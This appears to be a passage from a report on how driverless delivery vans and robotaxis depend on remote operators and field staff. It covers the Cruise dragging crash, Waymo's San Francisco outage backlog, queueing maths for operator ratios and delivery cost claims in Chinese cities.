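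One proposal is that a remote operator should drive or assist a vehicle only where the vehicle could complete a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the connection failed at that moment. A separate onboard system, designed only for this purpose, would carry out the manoeuvre. It would not need to be able to drive through roadworks, for example, only to reach an acceptable stop. It would still have to account for the vehicle's surroundings, because under the proposal a stop that ignores them does not qualify as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

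In a conceptual analysis, Brettin and colleagues list the modes in which a vehicle can operate and trace how it moves between them. Within its permitted conditions, the vehicle can be under automated or remote control, and a fault in either mode leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. At the edge of those conditions, it can hand over control or stop while it is still able to stop properly. If it crosses the edge without detecting it, or an operator deliberately takes it across, nobody can predict what it will do if a fault then occurs.

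The paper's example is a German motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The automated driving system can handle dry weather, and the remote system can also handle rain, including a safe stop if the connection fails. Neither can handle snow. An authority might therefore permit the vehicle to use the road in summer, when a remote operator can take over if it rains, but not in winter.

There was no experiment, so nobody knows how many crashes the rule would prevent or how often it would leave vehicles stranded. The rule would certainly have drawbacks. A van behind a double-parked lorry could cross the solid line with an operator's help only if it could bring itself to an acceptable stop after losing the connection in the oncoming lane. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the lorry to leave or for someone to come and move it. Remote driving would also be less useful at roadworks, where Hans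 and Walter thought it had a particular advantage. Hans is an author of both papers.

Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping system would in effect be a Level 4 system, since no driver could take over from it. A company able to build one for complicated roadworks might be close to automating the whole drive through them. Even so, the rule looks sensible, because it makes safety depend on equipment that engineers can test instead of a mobile network whose reliability they cannot guarantee. Brettin and colleagues accept that breaking the rule might be justified in an emergency, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

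The paper also distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state. A stationary, stable vehicle can still pose an unacceptable risk, depending on where it has stopped.

### A robot on the railway

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stopped on a railway line in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes. He said in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) that an Uber Eats courier had called the company to report its position, and that the train arrived within minutes. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to the federal transport safety board about the collision, said no injuries were reported.

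Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). Carl Hansen of Coco told *People* magazine that "human safety pilots" monitored the company's robots in real time and that the robots crossed those tracks several times a day, as quoted in Briefly's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*.

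If Dapelo's estimate is right, real-time monitoring did not get the robot off the tracks in a quarter of an hour. The monitoring staff may have noticed it immediately but been unable to move it, because remote commands have no effect on a robot with a broken motor or controller. Coco could still have sent someone to lift the robot away or asked the railway to stop the trains, but it is unclear whether it tried either. Companies whose robots cross railways should keep the railway's emergency number ready and tell staff to call it before trying to restart the robot.

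Patronis was worried about larger vehicles. He asked the safety board whether it was studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings, and whether its recommendations should differ for vehicles with and without passengers. The robot was small compared with the train, but a loaded delivery van could do far more damage, and an automated lorry could derail a train.

A robot that stops on a sidewalk can also endanger people. For example, it might stop to avoid a collision and block the kerb ramp at a pedestrian crossing while a wheelchair user is crossing the road. A person on foot could step around it, but the wheelchair user may have no other way onto the sidewalk and may have to wait in traffic.

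Software can prevent some of these stops by keeping a robot from stopping voluntarily on kerb ramps, crossings and railway tracks, and by making it wait to enter until there is room on the far side. This would not have helped if the robot in Miami lost the ability to move halfway across. To handle that kind of failure, the fleet needs a second way of moving the robot, or a person close enough to reach it.

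### The car that moved again

The Miami robot stayed still when it should have moved, but a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did the opposite on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. It had no passengers, and nobody was continuously monitoring it remotely.

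*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned from Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
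| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | It detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 m further on |

The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise had designed the robotaxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less serious one. The pedestrian was so close to the robotaxi's front that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat this as the wrong place to stop. It could have continued for up to 30 metres, but it stopped after six because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others,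 and it never detected that she was underneath.

The on-board computer had about half a second's warning before it sent a braking command. Koopman cites Exponent's calculations to argue that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided the impact, but Exponent's own summary suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable. The argument for on-board collision avoidance is that a computer can react faster than a remote person, but the computer still has to recognise the danger.

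### What the remote staff saw

The remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, because it began 0.05 seconds after the robotaxi stopped. Cruise interviewed them about a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, quoted in the reports Cruise filed, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the robotaxi "was already pulling over to the side".

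Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes show that one person saw the impact and another saw the robotaxi moving, but not that anyone realised the pedestrian was still underneath. One operator declined an interview with Quinn Emanuel's investigators, and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team had seen.

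The robotaxi may have kept moving for almost four seconds after the staff connected. An operator with a stop button and a total delay of 1.3 seconds might have shortened the dragging a little, but they would have had to understand a confusing scene almost instantly. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have stayed stopped until remote staff approved further movement. Waiting would have given them time to look at the side camera, which showed the pedestrian's legs.

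News of the dragging also took hours to spread within the company. The crash happened at 9.29 pm. At 3.45 am, an engineer who had identified the dragging from technical data held at the remote assistance centre reported it on an internal chat channel with 77 employees, and senior managers discussed it at meetings from 6 am. Cruise had issued a press statement that left out the dragging before the engineer posted his message. Remote operators may be the only employees who witness a crash, so a company needs to record immediately what they saw and pass it to whoever deals with the emergency services and regulators.

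### Cruise's fix and what carries over

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should take its fleet off the road until it had a fix. Senior managers decided the evidence did not justify this, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that would keep them stationary in similar cases (Fortune, 2023).

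This was a passenger car, and the details of its sensors, map and collision software may not apply to a delivery van. But a driverless van can also have blind spots close to its body, and nobody is aboard to get out and look underneath after a crash. The delivery van that dragged a scooter in Xianyang failed in much the same way. A 35 kg sidewalk robot is much less likely to trap an adult, though it could still make an injury worse by moving.

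A van that has hit something it cannot identify should normally stay still until a person has checked its cameras. But if it clips a barrier at a railway crossing, it may need to get off the tracks before anyone has time to look. Designers have to decide in advance which places are too dangerous to wait in. Everywhere else, the van has to wait for an operator, who may already be dealing with another vehicle.

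## How many vehicles one person can supervise

While an operator helps one vehicle, other vehicles that need help may have to wait. The wait depends on how often vehicles request help, how long each request takes and how many operators are on duty. Unless the law fixes the supervision ratio (the number of vehicles per remote operator on duty), a company can calculate it from the request rate, the handling time and how long it will let a vehicle wait.

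### Fan-out

Researchers who study how people work with robots have a quick estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they call "fan-out":

fan-out = (time a robot runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a delivery van drives for two hours between requests for help, and each request takes three minutes to handle. In those two hours the operator has time to help 40 other vans, so the fan-out is 41. If the operator had to drive each van remotely for 15 minutes instead, the fan-out would be nine. If a van needs constant watching, the fan-out is one.

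An operator could reach this ceiling of 41 vans only by working without a pause, and only if the vans needed help strictly in turn. Real vans get stuck at irregular times, so two or three will sometimes need help at once. A company that staffed to the ceiling would leave some of them waiting, even if the operator had been idle earlier in the day.

### Waiting for an operator

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the mathematics of such queues for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, and call centres still use one of his formulas, Erlang C, to decide how many people they need. The formula also applies to an illustrative fleet of 60 vans with the request rate and handling time above. The fleet sends 30 requests an hour. At three minutes each, they create 90 minutes of work, enough to occupy 1.5 operators. One operator would fall steadily behind, so the fleet needs at least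 two.

If *a* is the workload (here 1.5) and *c* is the number of operators on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is:

P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

mean wait = P(wait) × handling time ÷ (c − a)

With two operators, X is (1.5²/2) × 2/0.5, or 4.5, and the terms before it add up to 2.5. The chance of waiting is therefore 4.5/7, or 64 per cent. The mean wait for all vans, including those answered immediately, is 0.643 × 3/0.5, or 3.9 minutes. Vans that have to wait spend an average of six minutes in the queue.

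| Operators on duty | Vans per operator | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 64% | 3.9 minutes | 28% |
| 3 | 20 | 24% | 28 seconds | 2% |
| 4 | 15 | 7% | 5 seconds | 0.1% |

Adding a third operator cuts the mean wait by almost nine-tenths. Each of the three would be busy only half the time, which may look wasteful to an accountant, but short waits depend on operators having idle time.

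How long a van can wait for an operator depends on where it has stopped. A five-minute wait may not matter at the kerb but will in the middle of a junction. Aurora, an American company with driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. (This was a reply to Edward Markey, a US senator who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff.) That design limits the danger of a slow answer, though the lorry still arrives late. A van carrying cash might be able to wait only a few seconds because of the risk of robbery. On these figures, 60 such vans would need at least four operators.

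### The same ratio in a larger fleet

A supervision ratio means little without the size of the fleet. If 20 operators share 600 vans, each has 30, the same ratio as in the fleet of 60 vans with two operators. But only 16 per cent of requests have to wait, and the mean wait is about six seconds instead of 3.9 minutes, because all 20 operators are busy at once much less often than both operators in the smaller fleet.

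This advantage would allow the larger fleet to have fewer operators. With 18, its mean wait would be 22 seconds, slightly shorter than the small fleet's with three, although each operator would have 33 vans instead of 20. But the larger fleet would then be easier to overwhelm. Eighteen operators can answer 360 requests an hour and normally receive 300, so a rise of 20 per cent would use up their capacity. Three operators with 60 vans can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receive 30, so their load can double before they reach capacity.

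It also requires operators who can help a van in any city, but Cainiao's vans in Weifang need local centres, according to shengyang93. If 600 vans worked in ten cities, each with its own centre and three operators, the company would need 30 people on duty instead of 18, but it would have more spare capacity and staff who know the streets.

### When requests arrive together

Erlang C is accurate only if requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Any free operator must be able to take any request, and every van must wait until it gets an answer. Handling times must also follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. If every request took exactly three minutes, waits would be roughly half as long as the formula predicts.

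Real fleets differ from these conditions in ways that can shorten or lengthen the wait for an assistant. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says its vehicles resolve a "vast majority" of requests themselves before an assistant answers, which shortens the queue. But Waymo also matches each request to someone with the right certificate, so a vehicle may wait while assistants without that certificate are idle.

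The most important condition is that the vans' requests for help are independent of one another. A snowstorm, a faulty software update or a football crowd can stop many vans at the same time. If requests from the 60 vans rise fivefold, three operators who can answer 60 an hour receive 150, and the backlog at first grows by 90 an hour. The growth then slows because vans that are already waiting send no new requests. If the surge lasts, about 36 of the 60 vans will be stopped at any moment, each waiting about half an hour for three minutes of help. Ten operators could bring the mean wait back under half a minute, but they would need to be at their desks almost immediately.

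### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some vehicles stopped in already congested streets.

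Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a City Hall hearing in March 2026 that the robotaxis coped well at the start of the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the outage continued for hours into the evening, they met more junctions with dark traffic lights and sent more requests for help, and answers slowed. Waymo eventually suspended the service and sent its vehicles back to their depots in waves.

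Waymo's data for the state regulator list 1,593 stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis stuck for at least two minutes, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Both seem to have counted stoppages as vehicles. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so each stopped about twice on average.

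At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA. The city's emergency staff also struggled to reach Waymo, calling its hotline for first responders 31 times and once spending 53 minutes on hold. The same cause therefore left vehicles waiting for Waymo's assistants and people waiting to report those vehicles.

The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Seven thousand crossings over 11 hours is about 640 an hour. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026. If it had a similar number in December, and each confirmation took one minute, they could have answered 4,200 requests an hour. They could have handled a request from every crossing, along with some other work, if the requests were evenly spread. The requests may have been concentrated in a short period, each may have taken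 much longer than a minute, or only a few assistants may have had the right certificate. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Besides darkening traffic signals, the outage knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If some robotaxis lost their connection, extra assistants could not have helped them. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to move particular vehicles before the rest could go. An assistant who takes the oldest request first may spend time on a vehicle that has nowhere to go. A stopped vehicle also creates an exception for each vehicle behind it, so a backlog can produce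 more requests.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. This seems right in that the cars did what Waymo designed them to do. But the confirmation checks were part of that design, and Waymo has since changed them. Its vehicles now receive information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, though it could not say how many people it had added.

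Reducing the number of requests is probably the better remedy, because software can do it within minutes, while staff take longer to arrive. A company could also let one operator confirm that the power is out across a district and apply that answer to every vehicle there. This would be efficient, but a wrong answer would affect them all.

Another remedy is to take vehicles off the road early. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more people or transfers requests to another centre. The company can withdraw vehicles only while they can still move, so it has to act before the backlog looks serious. Waymo waited partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. A delivery operator has less reason to wait, since most parcels can sit in a parked van for a few hours. shengyang93 includes a controlled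 response to large-scale failures among the safety requirements for the Cainiao fleet, but does not describe how it works.

### What companies report

Waymo publishes the clearest staffing figure. It has over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. According to Waymo (2026), the 70 include its Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing. Fewer than 70 people may therefore be free for routine requests. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including those charging or parked, so the number of moving vehicles per assistant is lower. Waymo's letter gives both numbers but describes the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

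KQED reports that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but the letter gives 70 as the number on duty, which would require far more employees. Keeping three operators on duty day and night in the illustrative fleet takes 504 hours of work a week. Remote assistants at May Mobility, another American company, mostly work from 9.45 am to 6 pm, with 6 hours 55 minutes of actual working time. If each operator worked five such shifts a week, the fleet would need 15 operators, before allowing for holidays and illness. It would have 20 vans per operator on duty but only four per operator employed. By the same arithmetic, Waymo would need about 340 assistants to keep 70 on duty.

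Waymo's figures also imply an upper limit on how much help its robotaxis get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and Waymo provides 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, that would be less than two minutes per ride. The true figure must be lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

All seven American companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that a raw count of requests for help would mislead people, because its vehicles resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could meet it by publishing how many answers from remote staff its vehicles use per thousand miles. Motional, a robotaxi company, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent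 of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This shows that its vehicles have become better at getting round obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Less is known about delivery vehicles. No Chinese van fleet operator seems to publish its ratio of vehicles to supervisors or its intervention rate. Starship has reported a fall in interventions per kilometre but not the rate itself, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how many staff are needed.

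In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulated a Segway robot delivering popcorn on a crowded sidewalk network, with 100 runs for each of seven navigation methods. They counted the runs in which a collision tipped the robot over or hit it so hard that someone would have to come and recover it. This happened in 9 to 36 per cent of runs, depending on the method. The method with the lowest rate hardly moved and ran out of time in 91 per cent of its runs, so a low intervention rate can mean that a robot is barely moving.

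The most successful method delivered the popcorn intact and on time in 70 per cent of runs and needed recovery in 20 per cent. When Kim and colleagues tried it on a real sidewalk, two of eight runs needed recovery. The eight runs averaged 116 metres, so there were about two recoveries per kilometre. Starship could hardly make 125,000 road crossings a day at that rate, so these results are more relevant to research software in a difficult setting than to commercial fleets. They also concern people who walk to the robot and pick it up, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a control room would receive requests.

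| Fleet | Who reports it | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Waymo | Assistants on duty, including the Event Response Team | About 70 for some 3,000 vehicles |
| Six other American fleets | The companies, in letters to Markey | Nothing comparable | No ratio or intervention rate |
| Cainiao vans in Weifang | shengyang93 | Nothing comparable | No ratio or intervention rate |
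| Starship sidewalk robots | Starship | Staff interventions per kilometre | Down about 87%, with no absolute rate |
| Research sidewalk robots | Kim and colleagues | Physical recoveries, with no remote help | 9–36% of simulated runs, 2 of 8 real runs |

A delivery company could not safely adopt any of these figures as its own ratio. Forty-three vehicles per assistant may suit a robotaxi fleet whose requests take seconds and whose staff can help vehicles in several cities. A van fleet with longer requests and a small local control room would need fewer vehicles per assistant, and the company would have to measure its own request rate to find out how many fewer.

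### Speed, attention and breaks

The queueing formula shows why companies have a strong reason to hurry their staff. If operators in the illustrative fleet took 90 seconds per request instead of three minutes, two operators would keep the mean wait to 15 seconds, which is shorter than the wait with three operators at the slower pace. Waymo says in its letter that it judges assistants' performance by correctness and handling time. The balance between the two matters because wrong answers can be dangerous. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. There is no sign that haste caused that mistake.

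Operators can also be overloaded before the queue becomes intolerable. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in 2007 in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to new targets. Their performance and grasp of the situation deteriorated markedly with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people start to do badly when busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. Missiles are very different from parcel vans, so this threshold may not apply to vans. If it does, two operators supervising 60 vans would be overloaded, since each would be busy 75 per cent of the time.

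Monitoring creates the opposite problem, because there is usually nothing to do. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. Someone who watches a reliable fleet all day has a similar task, but the events they must notice are even rarer.

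Even a monitor who never lost concentration could miss an incident. A person who looks at 20 vans for five seconds each returns to the same van every 100 seconds. The van in Xianyang may have dragged the scooter for less time than that, so a monitor could have missed it entirely. Waymo avoids this problem by not asking its assistants to monitor vehicles. They answer a request, return to a common pool and wait for the next one. However, this means no human is watching when a vehicle makes a mistake without requesting help, and the ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant can't show how many vehicles one person could monitor.

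Companies differ widely on how long remote staff can work, according to their replies to Markey. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Tesla gives two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch in a shift with 7.5 hours of active work, and uses software to detect inattention. Aurora has 12-hour day and night shifts, and tells staff to leave their workstations during breaks. None of the three offers evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

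A company also has to cover breaks. If one of the three operators in the illustrative fleet goes to lunch and nobody takes over, the mean wait rises towards 3.9 minutes. To keep three people at their desks all day, a small control room therefore needs a fourth on the shift.

Automatic alarms can reduce the need for constant watching. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach a remote operator in about a tenth of a second. The van in Xianyang detected its collision, so a similar alert could have brought in a person while the van was still slowing down. Alarms can also use data that doesn't depend on the vehicle recognising its surroundings. If a robot's reported position has been on a railway line for 30 seconds, a person should check on the robot even if it hasn't requested help.

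## The work that stays on the street and in the depot

When control-room staff see a robot stuck on a railway line, they may have to send someone to lift it off. Such rescues are rare compared with the work people do every day to charge a delivery van, load it, and open and empty it at its destination.

### Preparing and loading the van

Before vans begin deliveries in Juye, a county in Shandong province, technicians survey each route in person and then test a van on it, according to Qilu Evening News's *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* (2026). The vans cannot drive on village roads without a detailed stored map, so technicians probably have to return when a road layout changes.

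Someone has to charge the vans, check their tyres and brakes, and wipe their cameras. In Shenzhen, bus companies have taken on part of this work. Their safety staff handle the vans' charging, parking and emergency support during daily rounds of the bus depots, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *深圳无人夜间物流* (2026).

In Zigong, Sichuan, a ZTO Express worker picks a starting point and a parcel station in a phone app and confirms with one tap. The van drives itself to the warehouse door, where staff load 600 to 800 parcels by hand and close the compartment, according to local reporters 池, 幸 and 李. Whoever closes the compartment is also responsible for securing the load, because nobody is aboard to notice if its door swings open or the parcels shift.

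### At the stop

About 15 minutes later, the Zigong van reaches a parcel station, whose staff unload it. It then drives back to the depot and parks. The routine in Wuhan is much the same. Couriers use their phones to call vans in for loading and set the route, and someone unlocks and empties the van on arrival, according to *武汉百台无人配送车常态化上岗，成本降两成但路权安全待考* (2026), a self-published Sina post about the city's 100 vans.

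Shops and private customers do more of the work themselves. The delivery company Meituan runs about 200 vans in Shenzhen, mostly for small merchants. The sender enters a code, loads the goods and sends the van off. The recipient comes downstairs, enters another code, unloads the goods and sends the van away, according to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *从配送十几箱水果到三四条轮胎* (2026). This check may be enough for fruit but not for cash, because anyone who has the code can open the door.

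In 潇湘晨报's *一部手机就可召唤无人车，长沙“AI快递员”上路* (2026), the sender loads the van and the recipient unloads it. The article also quotes Chen Hongbiao, a vice-president of the Changsha van maker 行深智能, as saying that scanning, loading and departure need no human intervention, which makes sense only if he isn't counting customers' work.

A driver can also carry a box indoors for someone who cannot lift it, or hand it to someone without a smartphone. Meituan plans to have riders fetch goods from upstairs and load the van, and other riders carry them up at the destination. This would help such customers, but each trip would again require a paid worker at both ends.

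### From van to metro and back

One of the more ambitious Shenzhen routes combines vans with the metro. A van from the retailer JD takes sealed crates from a warehouse in Pingshan district to a metro station, where staff carry them onto an off-peak train. A second van waits at the station exit in Bao'an, across the city, to take the crates to a sorting centre. Station staff carry the crates according to JD's account, relayed by United Daily News in *包裹搭地鐵、提早半天送到手！*, but train attendants do so according to 世界新聞網's *深圳首創無人車+地鐵 同城配送提早半天到貨 省60%運輸成本*.

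JD says the route avoids repeated loading and unloading between lorries, but someone still has to load the first van, move the crates to the train, move them to the second van and empty it. JD also claims a 60 per cent cut in transport costs, but does not say whether this counts the metro workers' time. If the metro company pays these workers and JD's fee does not cover their wages, part of the saving is a cost to the metro company.

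Equipment can reduce the lifting. In January 2025, Xinhua photographed staff pushing wheeled cages onto a van at Futian station, on an earlier route run by the courier company SF. In another Shenzhen project, robots that restock metro shops board the trains by themselves, but Shenzhen Government Online described this as still in testing.

### Withdrawing the attendant

Companies usually withdraw attendants in stages. At first, a safety driver sits at the wheel. TechNode's *Alibaba-backed self-driving startup DeepRoute.ai is making deliveries for courier Deppon* (2022) describes this stage in Shenzhen, where DeepRoute's vehicles carried freight overnight between a warehouse and three terminals. DeepRoute claimed that every shipment arrived on time, but punctuality doesn't show how often the drivers had to take over.

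A van without a cab has nowhere for an attendant to sit, so the attendant has to follow it, for instance on a scooter. In the last stage, the attendant moves to a control room as a remote operator. A draft regulation from Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, covers both arrangements by defining a safety officer as someone who can take over on site or remotely.

The evidence for each step comes from tests and the vehicle's record. Shanghai's 2023 technical plan for driverless testing, which covers highly automated cars, buses and lorries, lets a company apply to test without a safety officer only after testing with one. The company must also show that the vehicle can detect its own failures, respond safely and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Beijing's trial rules for delivery vehicles also separate testing from commercial use, allowing deliveries during commercial demonstration but not during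 road testing.

A van's record of trips without help can overstate its reliability. If it completes *n* trips without help, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate of needing help at about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 such trips, the van might still need a person on as many as three in every 100.

A trial could easily miss a problem like the one at a postal station in Luoyang, Henan province. The station's only van froze on the road twice in about a year of service, both times after emergency braking, and staff had to go out to it each time, according to Dahe Daily's *交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥”* (2026). If such failures come at random, a month-long trial of that van would have had about an 85 per cent chance of including none.

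### Sending someone out

Remote operators can clear some blockages without a visit. In Xi'an in November 2026, a driverless vegetable van sat through a green light for several minutes while buses queued behind it. The company said the van had detected an obstacle that wasn't there and staff had to get it moving remotely, according to Phoenix's *无人配送车停路口不走，多辆公交车被堵* (2026).

Other blockages need people on the spot. 快科技's *无人快递车与货车僵持20分钟不避让 最终被叉车硬核移走* (2026) describes a video of a van that met a lorry on a narrow country road and would not back up. Web users said the standoff lasted 20 minutes, until a forklift lifted the van aside. The account is unverified, but a van with no steering wheel is hard to move by hand, so a recovery team may need lifting gear or a tow truck.

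The police sometimes do the work instead. A traffic police chief in eastern Henan told Dahe Daily that vans did not respond to officers who were holding traffic for schoolchildren. After a long standoff, the officers moved people out of the way and let the van go first.

After a collision, someone has to look under the vehicle, help anyone who is hurt, warn oncoming traffic and talk to the police. Merchants who buy a Neolix van in Juye get five years of service in which the manufacturer handles breakdowns and accidents, but the manufacturer still needs somebody nearby to do the work.

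Shenzhen's trial rules for night driving set response times of five minutes online and 15 minutes on site. No company seems to publish how often it meets these targets. A remote operator can help vans in several cities, but a responder who averages 30 km/h can travel at most 7.5 km in 15 minutes, so the number of responders needed depends largely on the area they cover.

The night rules apply from 10 pm to 6 am, so keeping ten responders on duty would take at least 14 full-time employees on 40-hour weeks. At the Luoyang rate, the 100 or so vans on Shenzhen's night routes would together need about one visit every two days. Visits could be several times more frequent, because the Luoyang van makes half-hour trips and Shenzhen's vans can run for much longer. Even so, most responders would be idle most of the time, which is a good reason to give the job to bus depot staff who are already there.

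Having few field staff is risky because many vehicles can fail at once. On 31 March 2026, an apparent system fault stopped a number of Apollo Go robotaxis on roads in Wuhan. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours before the car pulled over. He waited in vain for the company's field staff, called the police, and got away only after 11 pm, when officers and an Apollo Go driver arrived, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*.

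How quickly staff can clear stuck robots also depends on how far away they are. At least 12 Coco robots jammed a Chicago sidewalk in August 2026, and the company said its team cleared them within minutes, 世界新聞網 reported. The robots were just leaving their base, so help was close.

### Work removed and work moved

Automation removes the driving between depots and stops, but most of the other tasks have moved to other people, who may or may not be paid for them.

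| Task | With a driver | With a driverless van | Who bears the cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving between sites | Courier or shuttle driver | Automated driving system | Delivery company or merchant, through the price of the van or trip |
| Loading | Driver or depot staff | Depot staff or sender | Delivery company or sender |
| Unloading at a parcel station | Driver, perhaps with station staff | Station staff | The station, often a small business |
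| Unloading at a shop or home | Usually the driver | Recipient | Recipient |
| Freeing a stuck vehicle | Driver | Remote operator, field staff or police | Delivery company, manufacturer or the public |

At a recycling company in Juye, two workers used to drive a lorry on up to three trips a day. The company says its driverless service now moves up to ten tonnes a day, in loads of a little over 500 kg. On the busiest days that means nearly 20 loads, and people still have to load and unload all ten tonnes.

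Mr Lin, a fruit wholesaler in Shenzhen, sends seven or eight orders a day by Meituan van, which saves him up to 100 yuan a day, or about 13 yuan an order. He and his staff used to drive the fruit over themselves. Now the customer's shop unloads the 10 or 20 boxes. If this takes a shop worker ten minutes at 30 yuan an hour, it costs the shop 5 yuan, more than a third of what Lin saves on the order.

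### What the savings leave out

Companies' claims about cost savings vary widely. Shenzhen Post reports a 10 per cent cut in operating costs at its Biling depot, according to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *首条无人车夜间快递线路开通* (2026). The Wuhan post claims 20 per cent, SF in Qingdao told 青岛早报 (2025) that it saves more than 40 per cent, and a Yunda manager told Xinhua that vans cut costs by nearly half. None of these claims includes a breakdown.

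A Neolix sales agent in Juye gave figures that can be checked. He said that a fully loaded van can carry parcels for 0.08 yuan each, against 0.24 yuan by conventional means. The van costs 125,000 yuan, or about 2,600 yuan a month for four years, including servicing and insurance. With 20 yuan a day for electricity, this comes to about 107 yuan a day. The cost per parcel then depends on how many parcels the van carries:

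| Parcels per van per day | Basis | Van cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | Shenzhen Post's daytime average at Biling, if five vans share 1,300 parcels | 0.41 yuan |
| 445 | Break-even with the conventional cost | 0.24 yuan |
| 600 to 1,000 | SF's estimate for its Neolix vans in Qingdao | 0.18 to 0.11 yuan |
| 1,330 | Volume needed to match the agent's claim | 0.08 yuan |

The agent's figure is therefore possible for a very busy van, but a van with little work could cost more than a driver. The calculation also leaves out wages for loading and unloading. If the conventional 0.24 yuan pays for a driver who also unloads, the comparison makes the van look cheaper than it is.

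In 2025, SF's 80 vans in Shenzhen did work that would have taken 35 workers and 35 ordinary shuttle vehicles, according to Shenzhen Government Online. At the Juye price, 80 vans would cost 208,000 yuan a month. Thirty-five couriers at big-city rates of 7,000 to 9,000 yuan a month would cost 245,000 to 315,000 yuan, so the vans would be cheaper even before counting the shuttle vehicles. But at the Wuhan post's figure of 4,000 to 5,500 yuan a month per van, the 80 vans would cost 320,000 to 440,000 yuan, and any saving would depend on what the shuttle vehicles cost.

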